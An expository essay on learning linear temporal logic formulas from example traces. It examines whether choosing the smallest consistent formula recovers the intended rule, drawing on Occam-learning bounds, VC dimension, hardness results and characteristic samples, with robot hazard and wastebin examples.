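# Does the Smallest Temporal Formula That Fits the Examples Capture the Intended Task?

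## Temporal formulas, examples and the rule of choosing the smallest

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a formal language for describing how a system behaves over time. Engineers use it to state requirements such as "every request is eventually answered", which software then uses to check a design, monitor a running system or plan a robot's route. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards, also use temporal formulas to define which behaviour earns a reward. According to *Do It for HER* (2026), most of that work relies on the version of LTL for runs that end.

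Writing such formulas by hand is slow and error-prone. The alternative is to collect examples of good and bad runs and let a program search for a formula that separates them. Usually many formulas do, so the program needs a rule for choosing among them. The most common rule is to return the smallest, but the smallest formula may not be the one that the person who supplied the examples had in mind.

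### Traces and temporal operators

A proposition is a basic statement that is true or false at each time step, such as "the robot is at the charger". A trace records which propositions hold at each step of one run. Braces list the propositions that hold at a step, and any proposition not listed is false at that step. For example, {moving}{moving}{goal} is the trace of a three-step run in which the robot moves for two steps and is then at the goal, and {} is a step at which no proposition holds.

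LTL builds formulas from propositions with the ordinary connectives (not, and, or, implies) and four temporal operators. A formula is true or false at each step of a trace, and a trace satisfies a formula when the formula is true at the first step. The definitions in the table follow De Giacomo and Vardi's *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, a standard reference for LTLf, the finite-trace version of LTL.

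| Formula | True at a step when | Example |
|---|---|---|
| X a | there is a next step and a is true there | X moving: the robot moves at the next step |
| F a | a is true now or at some later step | F goal: the robot reaches the goal at some point |
| G a | a is true now and at every later step | G (not hazard): the robot never enters the hazard |
| a U b | b is true now or later, and a is true at every step before that | moving U goal: the robot keeps moving until it reaches the goal |

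The trace {moving}{moving}{goal} satisfies all four examples. Until is the basic operator of the last three. In a trace of n steps, a U b is true at step i exactly when b is true at some step j, with i ≤ j ≤ n, and a is true at every step k with i ≤ k < j. F b is short for "true U b", and G b for "not F not b".

On a finite trace, X b is false at the last step whatever b is, and a U b is false if b never holds. *Time to Reason* (2026) works through both cases on a small trace. So "not X b" and "X not b" are different formulas, because at the last step the first is true and the second is false. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that G F b and F G b both mean only that b holds at the last step of a finite trace, whereas on an infinite trace G F b means that b keeps recurring forever. The formula "not X true" is true only at the last step, so it can mark where a trace ends.

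### Samples, consistency and size

A sample is a finite set of traces, each labeled positive if it satisfies the rule and negative if it violates it. A consistent formula is true on every positive trace and false on every negative one. The size of a formula is the number of nodes in its syntax tree, one for each occurrence of a proposition or operator, so G p has size 2. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (Bathie, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2025) uses this measure. *Learning Linear Temporal Properties* (Neider and Gavran, 2018) counts a repeated subformula only once. The choice of convention can change which formula is smallest.

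Suppose the whole sample is one positive trace, {p}{p}{p}. "Always p" (G p) fits it. So do "at some point p" (F p) and "p at the first three steps", written p and X(p and X p), which has size 7. These formulas differ on other traces. Only F p is true on {p}{}{}, and only G p is false on {p}{p}{p}{}. The sample gives no reason to prefer any of the three. None of them is the smallest consistent formula, because the proposition p has size 1 and also fits, as it is true of every trace in which p holds at the first step. The constant "true" fits as well, if the syntax includes it. In their survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?*, Neider and Roy (2025) note that with positive examples alone, the smallest consistent formula is this trivial one, which every trace satisfies.

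Negative examples help narrow the choice. Adding {p}{}{} to the sample as a negative trace rules out p and F p, leaving two formulas of size 2, G p and X p. They are not equivalent, since {}{p} satisfies X p and violates G p. A second negative trace, {}{p}{p}, rules out X p and leaves G p as the only smallest consistent formula. "p at the first three steps" also fits all three traces and is rejected only because it is longer.

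### Why learners ask for the smallest formula

If any consistent formula will do, the learning problem has a mechanical solution that is of little use. Neider and Gavran describe it. Take a positive trace u and a negative trace v, find the first step at which they differ, and write down the difference: a string of X operators to reach that step, then a proposition (or its negation) that is true in u and false in v. Call this formula d(u,v). Joining d(u,v) with "and" over all the negative traces gives a formula that is true of u and false of every negative trace. Joining the results with "or" over all the positive traces gives a formula that fits the whole sample:

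OR over positive u ( AND over negative v ( d(u,v) ) )

The construction works for any sample that does not contain the same trace under both labels. With 50 positive and 50 negative traces the formula has 2,500 clauses. (Neider and Gavran work with infinite traces, where two different traces must differ in some proposition. A finite trace can also be the opening stretch of another, and then the difference to record is where the shorter one ends.)

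Such a formula generalizes badly, as an example from *A Scalable Anytime Algorithm for Learning Fragments of Linear Temporal Logic* (Raha, Roy and colleagues, 2021) shows. A robot has to collect the contents of an office wastebin and then empty them into a container. In the positive trace, it spends four steps in the hallway, is in the office at step five and is at the container at step seven. In the negative trace, it is at the container at step five and in the office at step seven. The traces first differ at step five, so the recipe yields X X X X office, "the robot is in the office at step five". That formula is false of a good run in which the robot reaches the office one step late, and true of a bad run in which it stops at the container first and is in the office at step five.

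Neider and Gavran give two reasons for asking for a smallest formula instead. A formula that lists every difference overfits the sample, describing those particular traces and missing any pattern that would carry over to others. They also believe that people find smaller formulas easier to understand. Later authors repeat both points. Camacho and McIlraith (2019), in *Learning Interpretable Models Expressed in Linear Temporal Logic*, prefer simpler models because these tend to generalize better. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, would even accept a few errors on the sample to get a more readable formula.

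Neither the reason about prediction nor the one about the reader implies that the smallest consistent formula is the intended one, and the wastebin robot example shows how much the two can differ. Raha and colleagues add two negative traces in which the robot crosses a wet area. They then give a formula of size 10, F(office and F X container) and G(not wet), which means that the robot visits the office, visits the container later, and never enters the wet area. But in both new traces the robot is still in the hallway at step five, so X X X X office, of size 5, remains consistent. A learner that returns a smallest consistent formula therefore cannot return the ten-node rule from these four traces. Choosing the smallest formula rules out the 2,500-clause list, but when examples are few it can still favour a short formula that fits by coincidence.

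Neider and Gavran find a smallest formula with a satisfiability solver, a program that looks for true-or-false values that make a formula of propositional logic true. For a given n, they write a propositional formula whose variables record which operator or proposition sits at each of n nodes, how the nodes connect, and whether each node is true at each step of each trace. The solver can satisfy this formula exactly when a consistent LTL formula of size n exists, and the values it finds give that LTL formula. Their method tries size 1, then size 2, and so on, and stops at the first success, so no smaller formula can fit. It always stops, because the list of first differences is itself consistent and its size sets an upper limit.

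*Learning GR(1) Specifications from Traces* (2026) calls the resulting tool, Flie, seminal, and the problem it solves has become the standard one. In Neider and Roy's table of learners, six of the twelve entries guarantee a smallest formula. Finding one can take a lot of computation. The problem is NP-complete even for restricted parts of the logic, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time, and Raha and colleagues estimate that the number of candidate formulas grows roughly sevenfold with each extra node. Some newer tools replace the solver with enumeration. Bolt, the tool of Bathie and colleagues, builds formulas in order of size up to about 8 nodes, then looks for "and" and "or" combinations of them, which is faster but no longer guarantees a smallest formula.

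Ties are a separate problem. Neider and Gavran state that several inequivalent formulas can be smallest for the same sample, and they impose no preference among them. Their program returns whichever one the solver finds, although a user can ask for more. Learners that enumerate formulas can hide ties. The enumeration that Bolt builds on saves work by keeping only one formula from each group with the same truth values at every step of the sample's traces, even though formulas in a group may differ on other traces.

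### A running example: the hazard and the goal

The instruction "do not enter the hazard before reaching the goal" can be written as the formula (not h) U g, where h means "the robot is in the hazard" and g means "the robot is at the goal". The formula has size 4. The trace {}{}{g} satisfies it. So does {g}{h}, because the formula puts no limit on the hazard once the robot has reached the goal. The trace {}{h}{g} violates it.

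The trace {}{}{} violates it too, although the robot never enters the hazard. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) explains U as requiring the second part to hold eventually. A weaker reading of the English sentence would accept a robot that stays out of the hazard and never arrives. In LTL that reading is ((not h) U g) or G(not h), which people usually write with a separate operator, weak until.

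Suppose the target is the strong version, (not h) U g, and the learner is given {}{}{g} as a positive trace and {}{h}{g} as a negative one. No formula of size 1 or 2 is consistent with both. At size 3, G(not h), "never enter the hazard", and X(not h), "no hazard at step two", both fit, so the learner stops before it reaches (not h) U g, which has size 4. Adding {g}{h} as a positive trace eliminates every formula of size 3. Now (not h) U g is a smallest consistent formula, but in a syntax with "implies", so is (F h) implies g. This formula means that if the robot ever enters the hazard, it must have been at the goal at the first step. Few people would mean that by the instruction. Adding {}{g}{h} as a positive trace rules it out.

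### Prediction, equivalence and intent

"The right formula" may mean different things. The target formula is the one that labels the traces, and in a controlled test the experimenter knows it. The intended task is the rule a person meant, whether or not anyone has written it as a formula.

Prediction is about new traces from the same source. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, measure it as the probability that the learned formula and the target give different labels to a trace w drawn from a distribution D:

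err(learned, target) = Pr over w from D [ learned and target disagree on w ]

Equivalence is stricter than low error because the two formulas must agree on every possible trace. Roy and Huang treat these as separate goals and note that a guarantee of low error does not imply equivalence. In the hazard example, suppose that every recorded run stops as soon as the robot reaches the goal, and that the goal is never hazardous. Then "G(not h) and F g" has zero error against the target "(not h) U g". The formulas are still not equivalent, because a run that reaches the goal safely and then enters the hazard satisfies only the target.

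Whether a sample identifies a single formula, up to equivalence, depends on which formulas the learner considers. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples (full version)* (ten Cate, Fisman and Ohayon, 2026) gives a small example. The target "p and X p" fits the positive trace {p}{p} and the negative traces {}{p} and {p}{}. If formulas may use only X and "and", every formula that fits these three traces is equivalent to the target. But if formulas may also use "or", then "(p and X p) or q" fits too, because q never holds in the examples.

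Even when the learned formula and the target are equivalent, it remains open whether the formula captures the intended task. Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples*, describe a developer who wants to keep a robot from getting stuck in a dangerous region R. The developer supplies a good run through regions A, B, B and so on, and a bad run through B, R, R and so on. A learner may return "start in A, then stay in B forever", which fits both runs but leaves out what the developer cared about. Even the single proposition A separates the two runs. More examples would help here, because the developer can tell a good run from a bad one.

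More examples do not help when the labels come from a formula that misstates the task. Suppose a person would accept a robot waiting safely at the charger all day, but an experimenter writes that person's rule as (not h) U g. Every run spent at the charger then gets a negative label. A learner that returns (not h) U g scores perfectly on prediction and equivalence, even though the formula rejects runs the person would accept. A test that compares the output only with the experimenter's formula cannot detect this mistake.

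## Theorems on prediction: what Occam learning guarantees

The best-known mathematical argument for short hypotheses concerns prediction. In *Occam's Razor*, Blumer, Ehrenfeucht, Haussler and Warmuth (1987) proved that a program that can quickly find a nearly smallest hypothesis consistent with its data will also predict new examples well, given enough random examples to learn from. They worked within probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a framework Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A PAC learner gets random examples labeled by an unknown target and must, with high probability, return a hypothesis that rarely disagrees with the target on new examples from the same source. The theorem covers any hypotheses written as strings of symbols, including LTL formulas.

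### Counting formulas

The core of the proof is a counting argument about a finite class H of formulas that includes the target. Let e be the highest acceptable error rate, and d the acceptable probability of getting a formula with a higher one. The sample consists of m independent random traces, labeled by the target.

Call a formula bad if its error is above e. On one random trace, a bad formula agrees with the target with probability less than 1 − e. Because the traces are independent, it fits all m of them with probability less than (1 − e)^m. There are at most |H| bad formulas, and the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. Hence

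Pr(some bad formula fits the sample) ≤ |H| (1 − e)^m ≤ |H| exp(−em)

Requiring the right-hand side to be at most d and solving for m gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/d)) / e

With that many traces, the probability is at least 1 − d that every formula with error above e fails on at least one trace. In that case, any consistent formula the learner returns has error at most e.

For example, LTL with three propositions, four unary operators (not, X, F, G) and four binary operators (and, or, implies, U) has 3 syntax trees of size 1 and 4 × 3 = 12 of size 2. It has 84 trees of size 3: 48 with a unary operator applied to a tree of size 2, and 36 with a binary operator joining two propositions. The table continues the count and gives the number of traces for e = 0.1 and d = 0.05.

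| Largest size allowed | Trees of exactly that size | Trees up to that size | Traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 41 |
| 2 | 12 | 15 | 58 |
| 3 | 84 | 99 | 76 |
| 4 | 624 | 723 | 96 |
| 5 | 5,088 | 5,811 | 117 |
| 6 | 43,392 | 49,203 | 138 |
| 10 | 304,195,584 | 340,404,339 | 227 |

So 117 random traces are enough for formulas of up to five nodes, and each extra node adds about 21 more, rising towards 24 for large formulas. The number of formulas grows very quickly with size, but the bound depends only on its logarithm. The wastebin rule from the previous section can be written with ten nodes, so 227 traces are enough for it, whereas the example there had four traces. The bound overcounts the formulas, since it treats "p and p" and "not not p" as separate although both mean p.

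The theorem of 1987 deals with a learner that does not know the target's size in advance. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, restate its central definition. An Occam algorithm runs in polynomial time and, given m examples of a target whose description has length s, returns a consistent hypothesis of length at most

s^c × m^α, for constants c ≥ 1 and 0 ≤ α < 1

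A learner that always finds the smallest consistent hypothesis meets the length condition with c = 1 and α = 0, because the target is consistent and the output is therefore never longer than the target. If B is the length limit in bits, fewer than 2^(B+1) strings fit within it, so ln|H| is below (B + 1) ln 2. Since α is less than 1, B grows more slowly than m, so the counting bound holds once m is large enough, which gives the guarantee.

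### What the traces have to be like

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) states that the independence of the examples is the only assumption in this kind of theory that one cannot verify. It gives the example of weather prediction, where independence is a reasonable approximation for days that are far enough apart. For temporal formulas, whole traces must be independent of each other, but the steps within a trace can depend on each other in any way. A hundred overlapping windows cut from one long log are not a hundred independent traces.

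The argument also requires the target's label on every trace drawn, positive or negative. If the sample keeps only the positive traces, the bound holds only for the error on positive traces, where the constant formula "true" has zero error. A sample with equal numbers of positive and negative traces weakens the guarantee less, because a formula with error at most e on a half-and-half mixture has error at most 2e on each class, and so at most 2e on any other mixture of the two.

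People who teach by demonstration usually break the independence assumption, because they choose what to show. In the hazard example, suppose someone demonstrates the good run {}{}{g} 59 times and the bad run {}{h}{g} 59 times. These 118 traces, one more than the table requires, rule out exactly the formulas that one copy of each run would rule out, so "never enter the hazard" is still a smallest consistent formula. The proof fails where it multiplies probabilities as if each of the m traces were a separate chance to catch a bad formula.

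Choosing the traces instead of drawing them at random can also help. In the previous section, the traces {g}{h} and {}{g}{h} each eliminated a particular wrong formula, and a random source might take a long time to produce either. A guarantee for chosen traces requires a different kind of theorem, about characteristic samples, which force a given learner to return the target.

The last assumption is that new traces come from the same distribution as the sample. This is a strong assumption when a robot will act on the formula. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam’s Razor*, quotes the philosopher Kevin Kelly's objection that beliefs guide action, and actions can change the distribution the evidence came from. If the sample records people driving a robot, and a planner then optimizes the robot's route to satisfy the learned formula, the planner may favour runs that people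 never made. A 1% error on human runs does not bound the error on the planner's runs.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the guarantee is about the learning procedure. With d = 0.05, at most one sample in twenty leads to a formula with error above e. Sterkenburg cautions that this does not mean there is a 95% probability that the formula learned from a particular sample has error of at most e.

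### Low error without equivalence

The two inequivalent formulas in the previous section agreed on every run the source could produce. With a tolerance of e, the learner can also be wrong on runs that do occur, provided they are rare. Take (not h) U g as the target again, and suppose that in 1% of runs the robot passes through the hazard and then reaches the goal. The formula F g, "reach the goal at some point", disagrees with the target on exactly those runs, so its error is 1%. A sample of 117 random traces contains none of them with probability 0.99^117, or about 31%. F g then fits the sample, and a learner that searches for the smallest formula stops at size 2 or below, before it reaches the target, which has size 4.

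The theorem still holds, because 1% is well under 10%. But the learned formula omits the hazard, which was the point of the instruction. Setting e at 1% raises the requirement for five-node formulas from 117 traces to 1,167, and a learned formula can still omit a hazard that occurs once in a thousand runs. Safety rules are often about rare events, so this seems to me the practical limit of the theorem even when its assumptions hold.

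### A code in place of a size limit

Langford gives a more general version of the bound that needs no limit on size. Before seeing any data, assign each formula c a weight P(c), with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then run the counting argument with a separate risk allowance for each formula, d × P(c) in place of an equal share. The allowances add up to at most d, so with probability at least 1 − d every consistent formula c satisfies

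error of c ≤ (ln(1/P(c)) + ln(1/d)) / m

Such weights can come from a code. If each formula has a binary codeword, and a reader can always tell where a codeword ends, then P(c) = 2^(−number of bits) is a valid choice. A simple code of this kind for LTL puts each operator before its arguments, so that (not h) U g becomes "U not h g". The grammar above has eleven symbols, so four bits can encode each one, and a formula of size n takes 4n bits.

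With 117 random traces and d = 0.05, this code gives a consistent formula of size 2 an error bound of 7%, one of size 5 a bound of 14% and one of size 10 a bound of 26%. Here the smallest consistent formula does come with the best guarantee. (The bound for size 5 is worse than the 10% in the table because the code also leaves room for every larger formula. Getting back to 10% takes 169 traces.)

However, the bound holds for any code fixed in advance. For example, we could give the one-bit codeword 0 to a bizarre formula, such as "the robot is in the hazard at steps 2, 3, 5 and 7 and at no other step", and put a 1 in front of every other codeword. If the bizarre formula happened to fit 117 random traces, its error bound would be 3.2%, lower than that of any other formula. Every other codeword becomes one bit longer, which raises the bound for (not h) U g from 12.0% to 12.6%.

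That guarantee is sound. If someone names a formula beforehand and it then fits 117 random traces, that is good evidence that it predicts well, however long it is. The bizarre formula isn't a problem in practice because it will almost certainly fail to fit. Langford also proves that the general bound is nearly as tight as possible. For any choice of weights, there is a learning problem on which the true error reaches the bound with probability close to d. Removing the dependence on the code therefore requires extra information about the problem.

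The same approach works when labels are noisy or the formula is allowed some mistakes. The bound then becomes the error rate on the sample plus a margin,

square root of ( (ln(1/P(c)) + ln(1/d)) / 2m )

and this is much more demanding. For a five-node formula, a margin of 10% takes 843 traces where a perfect fit takes 169. (Minimum description length, a related method, also counts the bits needed to encode the data.)

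### Does the theorem favour simple formulas?

The finite-class bound applies to every consistent formula in the class. A learner that returned the largest consistent formula of up to five nodes would get the same guarantee from the same 117 traces as one that returned the smallest. A learner restricted to the 5,088 trees of exactly five nodes would get it from 116 traces, if one of those trees were the target.

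In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor*, the philosopher Herrmann (2020) used this kind of observation to criticise the standard reading of the theorem. He stated and proved a very similar theorem about learners that favour complex hypotheses. If the original theorem justifies Occam's razor, then by the same reasoning the new one justifies an "Anti-Occam's Razor". Herrmann argues that learning works because the learner restricts itself to a class of hypotheses that grows only polynomially and is sure to contain one that is approximately correct. He thinks this last condition, which he calls a similarity property, is an unstated assumption on which the result mostly depends.

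Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that the anti-Occam learner is not well defined, because there is usually no most complex hypothesis; one can always write a longer description. This is true of LTL, where one can put "not not" in front of any formula. They also deny that Occam algorithms need a similarity assumption. The length limit s^c × m^α is never below s, so the hypotheses within it always include the target. A learner that starts at size 1 and works upwards eventually reaches the target, whatever it is. By contrast, confining a learner to an arbitrary set of complicated formulas requires the prior assumption that the target is among them.

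This reply answers part of the criticism, but Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann's conclusion that the theorem gives no reason to believe simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. They treat size as a pragmatic way to organize the search, because it has a natural lower limit and the number of hypotheses at each level stays manageable. They allow that some other discrete parameter with a lower limit could in principle serve the same purpose. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which all learners do equally badly on average over every possible target, so a preference for simplicity can help only if the targets one meets tend to be simple.

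The statistician Cosma Shalizi had made a related objection earlier, in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010). He argues that the proof works because there are few short rules, and that any other equally small set of rules would do. His example lists all rules in some order and considers only those at position k^(k^k), where k is a prime no larger than the number of examples. For 117 examples there are 30 such rules, nearly all of them enormously long programs. If one of the 30 fits all 117 examples, the counting bound puts its error below 5.5% with 95% confidence, which is a tighter bound than the guarantee for five-node formulas.

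Keinath-Esmail and Louis discuss a similar construction and object that, without prior knowledge, there is no reason to expect the target in such a set. I think they are right, but this supports searching in an order that eventually reaches every formula, and many orders do. Shalizi doubts that they are fair to Herrmann. He thinks the anti-Occam algorithms are well defined but depend on the choice of representation, as the original Occam algorithms do. He also thinks that Occam's razor should be about truth, and that a model known to be wrong can sometimes predict better than the correct one.

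Sterkenburg defends simplicity on the grounds that the theory favours simple classes of hypotheses. He agrees that it does not favour simple individual hypotheses, since which ones count as simple depends on the language. He measures the simplicity of a class by its Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number k such that, for some k examples, the hypotheses in the class can produce all 2^k possible labelings. This number does not depend on how the hypotheses are written. The 5,811 formulas in the table have a VC dimension of at most 12, because 13 traces have 8,192 possible labelings, more than the number of formulas. LTL as a whole has an infinite VC dimension, because the recipe of joining up first differences, described in the previous section, yields a formula for every labeling of any finite set of traces.

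A central theorem of the field states that a learner can have a PAC guarantee that holds for every source, with a sample size fixed in advance, exactly when the VC dimension of its class is finite. The lower the dimension, the better the guarantee. Sterkenburg concludes that someone who wants such a guarantee should express what they already know as the simplest class that knowledge allows. The guarantee is that the learned formula will be about as good as the best one in the class, which may itself be poor if the class is badly chosen. Dropping U from the syntax would make the class smaller and the guarantee slightly stronger, but it would exclude (not h) U g.

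This supports setting a size limit before looking at the data, which is not quite what an LTL learner does when it returns the smallest formula that fits. Sterkenburg's (2025) sequel, subtitled *Regularization*, comes closer. It considers a sequence of classes, such as formulas of size up to 1, up to 2 and so on, each with a weight. The learner minimizes the sample error plus a penalty that rises with the VC dimension of the class and falls with its weight. If the weights shrink as size grows, this rule favors a smallest formula among those that fit perfectly, but it may pick a still smaller one that makes a few mistakes. Sterkenburg defends the rule as a way to get reliable guarantees without assuming that the truth is simple. But the user must choose the sequence and the weights, and a strange sequence gets guarantees of the same form.

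As far as I can tell, the papers conflict less than their titles suggest. None of them claims that the theorem makes the smallest consistent formula more likely to be the target. Neider and Gavran also want small formulas because people find them easier to read, and this dispute does not affect that reason.

### From learnability back to short hypotheses

Under the 1987 theorem, a class is PAC learnable in polynomial time if an Occam algorithm exists for it. Board and Pitt proved a partial converse in 1990, that an Occam algorithm exists for any class that is PAC learnable in polynomial time and closed under exception lists. A class is closed under exception lists if one can take any hypothesis in it and a finite list of examples, and efficiently write a new hypothesis in the class that differs from the old one on exactly those examples.

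Their construction starts from any PAC learner and a sample of m examples. It runs the learner on examples drawn at random from that sample, with a target error rate that shrinks slowly as m grows. The resulting hypothesis is wrong on only a small fraction of the sample, and an exception list corrects those mistakes. The corrected hypothesis fits the whole sample, and its complexity grows more slowly than m because the list covers a shrinking share of the examples.

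Keinath-Esmail (2023), in *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms*, found a gap between this result and the original definition. An Occam algorithm in the original sense is given only the sample, but Board and Pitt's algorithm also needed the size of the target and the permitted risk d, and the complexity of its output could grow as d shrank. Keinath-Esmail calculates substitutes for both numbers from the sample size. Once the sample is large enough, the substitute for the target size is at least the true size and the substitute for d is at most the true d, so the learner still works, and the complexity of its output no longer depends on d. The repaired theorem applies to the version of Occam algorithms that measures complexity by VC dimension.

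Keinath-Esmail lists Boolean formulas, decision trees and deterministic finite automata (machines with finitely many states that read a trace step by step and accept or reject it) among the classes closed under exception lists. LTL on finite traces is also closed under exception lists. One can change the label of a single trace by writing out the whole trace with X operators and a marker for its end, then attaching this description to the formula with "or" to accept the trace or "and not" to reject it. So if any polynomial-time learner can PAC learn these formulas, an Occam algorithm can too. Keinath-Esmail and Louis point out that this implies little about simplicity, because nothing suggests that the Occam algorithm learns better than the original learner.

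### The cost of finding the smallest formula

Blumer and his co-authors asked only for a nearly smallest hypothesis because finding the smallest is NP-hard for many classes. Their longer paper, *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989), uses a fast method to find a sufficiently simple explanation of the data rather than the simplest one.

LTL is one of the hard cases. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2023) proved this in *Learning Temporal Properties is NP-hard* for the full logic on infinite traces, by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into a learning problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to a list of variables satisfies every clause in a set, where each clause is an "or" of three variables or negated variables. The translation has two propositions for every variable, one for "true" and one for "false", and a positive trace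 for every clause. The size limit allows only one proposition per variable, so any formula that fits the traces within that limit encodes an assignment that satisfies every clause.

The difficulty comes from the binary operators. Bordais, Neider and Roy (2024), in *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties*, show that deciding whether a consistent formula of a given size exists is NP-complete for every selection of binary operators, as long as the formula may use any number of them. If one fixes a maximum number beforehand, the problem becomes solvable in polynomial time. That is some comfort, since (not h) U g has a single binary operator and the wastebin rule has two. (They count repeated subformulas once.)

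In *The Complexity of Learning Linear Temporal Formulas from Examples*, Fijalkow and Lagarde (2021) proved that learning formulas from finite traces is NP-complete for three fragments: X with "and", F with "and", and F and X with both "and" and "or". They also studied how close a fast algorithm can get to the smallest formula. In the fragment with X and "and", a formula lists what must hold at certain steps, and a greedy method repeatedly adds the step that rules out the most remaining negative traces. With n positive and n negative traces, this method finds a formula at most log(n) times as large as the smallest. No polynomial-time algorithm can do essentially better unless P = NP, because choosing the steps is as hard as covering a set with as few subsets as possible.

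For F with "and", Fijalkow and Lagarde give an algorithm whose output is at most n times the smallest size, and prove that no polynomial-time algorithm achieves a factor of log(n) (again unless P = NP). They cite an earlier result that finite automata are even harder to approximate, since no polynomial-time algorithm can get within any polynomial factor of the smallest automaton.

These factors matter for prediction because they determine whether an algorithm meets the Occam definition. A factor of log(n) grows more slowly than any power of the sample size, so the greedy method qualifies. A factor of n grows linearly with the sample size, which violates the condition α < 1, so the 1987 theorem gives no guarantee for the F algorithm, though another argument might. Settling for a nearly smallest formula can also greatly increase the number of traces the guarantee requires. Suppose the target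 takes 20 bits, as a five-node formula does in the code above. If the learner never exceeds 20 bits, 176 traces are enough for 10% error with 95% confidence. If it may return formulas longer by a factor of the square root of m, the same calculation gives about 19,300 traces.

Sometimes a formula's size hardly matters for prediction. With two possible letters at each step, as Fijalkow and Lagarde assume, a formula built from X and "and" can require only one of three things at each step: the first letter, the second letter, or nothing. On traces of at most ten steps, there are therefore at most 3^10 = 59,049 different rules, and 140 random traces are enough for any consistent rule to have error at most 10%. One consistent rule that is easy to find requires every letter on which all the positive traces agree. Its formula can have 28 nodes when the smallest consistent formula has only one, but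 the same error bound applies to both.

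## Theorems on identification: when enough examples force the right formula

A learned formula can have low error on random traces and still omit a rare hazard. Other theorems guarantee more than low error. If the sample contains the right traces, the learned formula is equivalent to the target.

### Forcing the target

The proof for the smallest consistent formula is short. Let s be the size of the target formula, built from a fixed, finite set of propositions and operators.

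1. Only finitely many formulas have size s or less.
2. Each of these that is not equivalent to the target disagrees with it on at least one trace. Put one such trace into the sample for each of them, with the label the target gives it.
3. The target fits this sample, so a smallest consistent formula has size at most s. But every formula of that size fails on some trace unless it is equivalent to the target. So any smallest consistent formula is equivalent to the target.

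Adding more correctly labeled traces does not change the result, because the target still fits and the eliminated formulas still do not. A finite sample with this property is called a characteristic sample for the learner. Ties no longer matter, since all the tied formulas are equivalent.

In the hazard example, the target (not h) U g has size 4. With two propositions and the eight operators counted in the previous section, there are 378 syntax trees of up to four nodes, so 377 traces are enough, but five will do. The first section ended up with three positive traces, {}{}{g}, {g}{h} and {}{g}{h}, and one negative trace, {}{h}{g}. Exactly two of the 378 trees fit all four traces: the target and (X h) implies g, "if the robot is in the hazard at step two, it is at the goal at step one". Adding the negative trace {}{}{h}{g} rules out the implication. These five traces are therefore a characteristic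 sample for a learner that returns the smallest formula in this syntax.

Returning the smallest formula that fits is a case of learning by enumeration, a method from E. Mark Gold's 1967 work on language learning. Gold's learner receives an endless stream of examples and may revise its guess after each one. It identifies the target in the limit if, from some point on, its guesses stay the same and are correct. Learning by enumeration achieves this by listing the hypotheses in a fixed order and always returning the first one that fits the examples so far. *Characterizing LTL Formulas by Examples* (ten Cate, Fisman and colleagues, 2026) uses Gold's method to show that every LTL formula has a characteristic sample of finite traces. The proof lists shorter formulas first and breaks ties alphabetically, so its learner returns a smallest consistent formula.

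If the syntax is restricted, there may be no formula that fits the sample, so the search needs a size limit. Bordais and Neider (2025) provide one in *A framework for computing upper bounds in passive learning settings*. If two parts of a formula have the same truth value at every step of every trace in the sample, one can replace the other without affecting the fit. A formula with no such duplicates has at most 2^N distinct parts, where N is the total number of steps in the sample. So if no formula up to that size fits (counting repeated subformulas once), no larger formula will. The five hazard traces have 15 steps, which gives a limit of 32,768.

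### Samples that exclude every rival

The five hazard traces do not rule out longer alternatives. The formula "((not h) U g) or X X X X g" has ten nodes and also fits, because none of the traces has a fifth step. A unique characterization is a finite sample that rules out such alternatives too, so the only formulas in the class that fit it are the target and its equivalents. Given such a sample, any learner that returns a consistent formula from the class will return the target or an equivalent, regardless of how it chooses among formulas.

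ten Cate and colleagues, building on earlier work by Marie Fortin and others, determined which sets of operators allow this for every formula. Their answer covers finite traces with at least two propositions. A set that includes a temporal operator works exactly when it is contained in one of the six sets below. XF counts as a single operator here, meaning "at some later step", whereas F includes the present step.

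| Operators allowed | Why a finite sample is enough |
|---|---|
| XF, X, and, true | One positive trace limits how far ahead a formula can look |
| F, XF, X, true | The same |
| F, or, true, false | There are only finitely many inequivalent formulas |
| F, not, true, false | The same |
| X, not | Each formula is a chain of next-step operators, which short traces identify |
| XF, not | Each formula reduces to a similar chain |

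For the first two operator sets, the positive trace has n + 1 steps, and every proposition is true at every step. A formula built from these operators is true of this trace only if it looks at most n steps ahead. Finitely many inequivalent candidates remain, and each wrong one can be eliminated with a trace of its own.

None of the six sets contains U, and none contains both "and" and "or". So any language with all the Boolean connectives and a temporal operator fails. The hazard rule is outside all six sets because it uses U, and the wastebin rule, F(office and F X container) and G(not wet), is outside them because it combines F with "and".

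The reason is usually that every finite sample has a longest trace. Suppose the target is F p, "p at some point", and the longest trace has m steps. Then "p within the first m steps" agrees with F p on the entire sample. Adding a trace where p first holds at step m + 1 eliminates this rival, but "p within the first m + 1 steps" still fits, so no finite sample eliminates every rival.

The target F(p and q), "p and q hold together at some point", has a different set of rivals:

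F(p and F q), F(p and F(q and F p)), F(p and F(q and F(p and F q))), ...

A step at which p and q both hold satisfies every rival formula, because F includes the present. So no positive trace can separate the rivals from the target. A negative trace has no such step, so each level of nesting needs a later step than the level before. A rival with more levels than the longest negative trace has steps is therefore false on all the negative traces, and so it fits all the examples.

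U allows a similar construction. The formula (p U q) U (p U r) means that p or q holds at every step until r does. Its rivals p U (q U (p U (q U ... r))) limit how often p and q can alternate, and a rival with a high enough limit fits any finite sample. (The full version of the paper by ten Cate and colleagues uses (p U q) U r as the target for the same rivals. That choice does not quite work, since the single trace {p}{r} violates the target and satisfies all the rivals that contain a U.)

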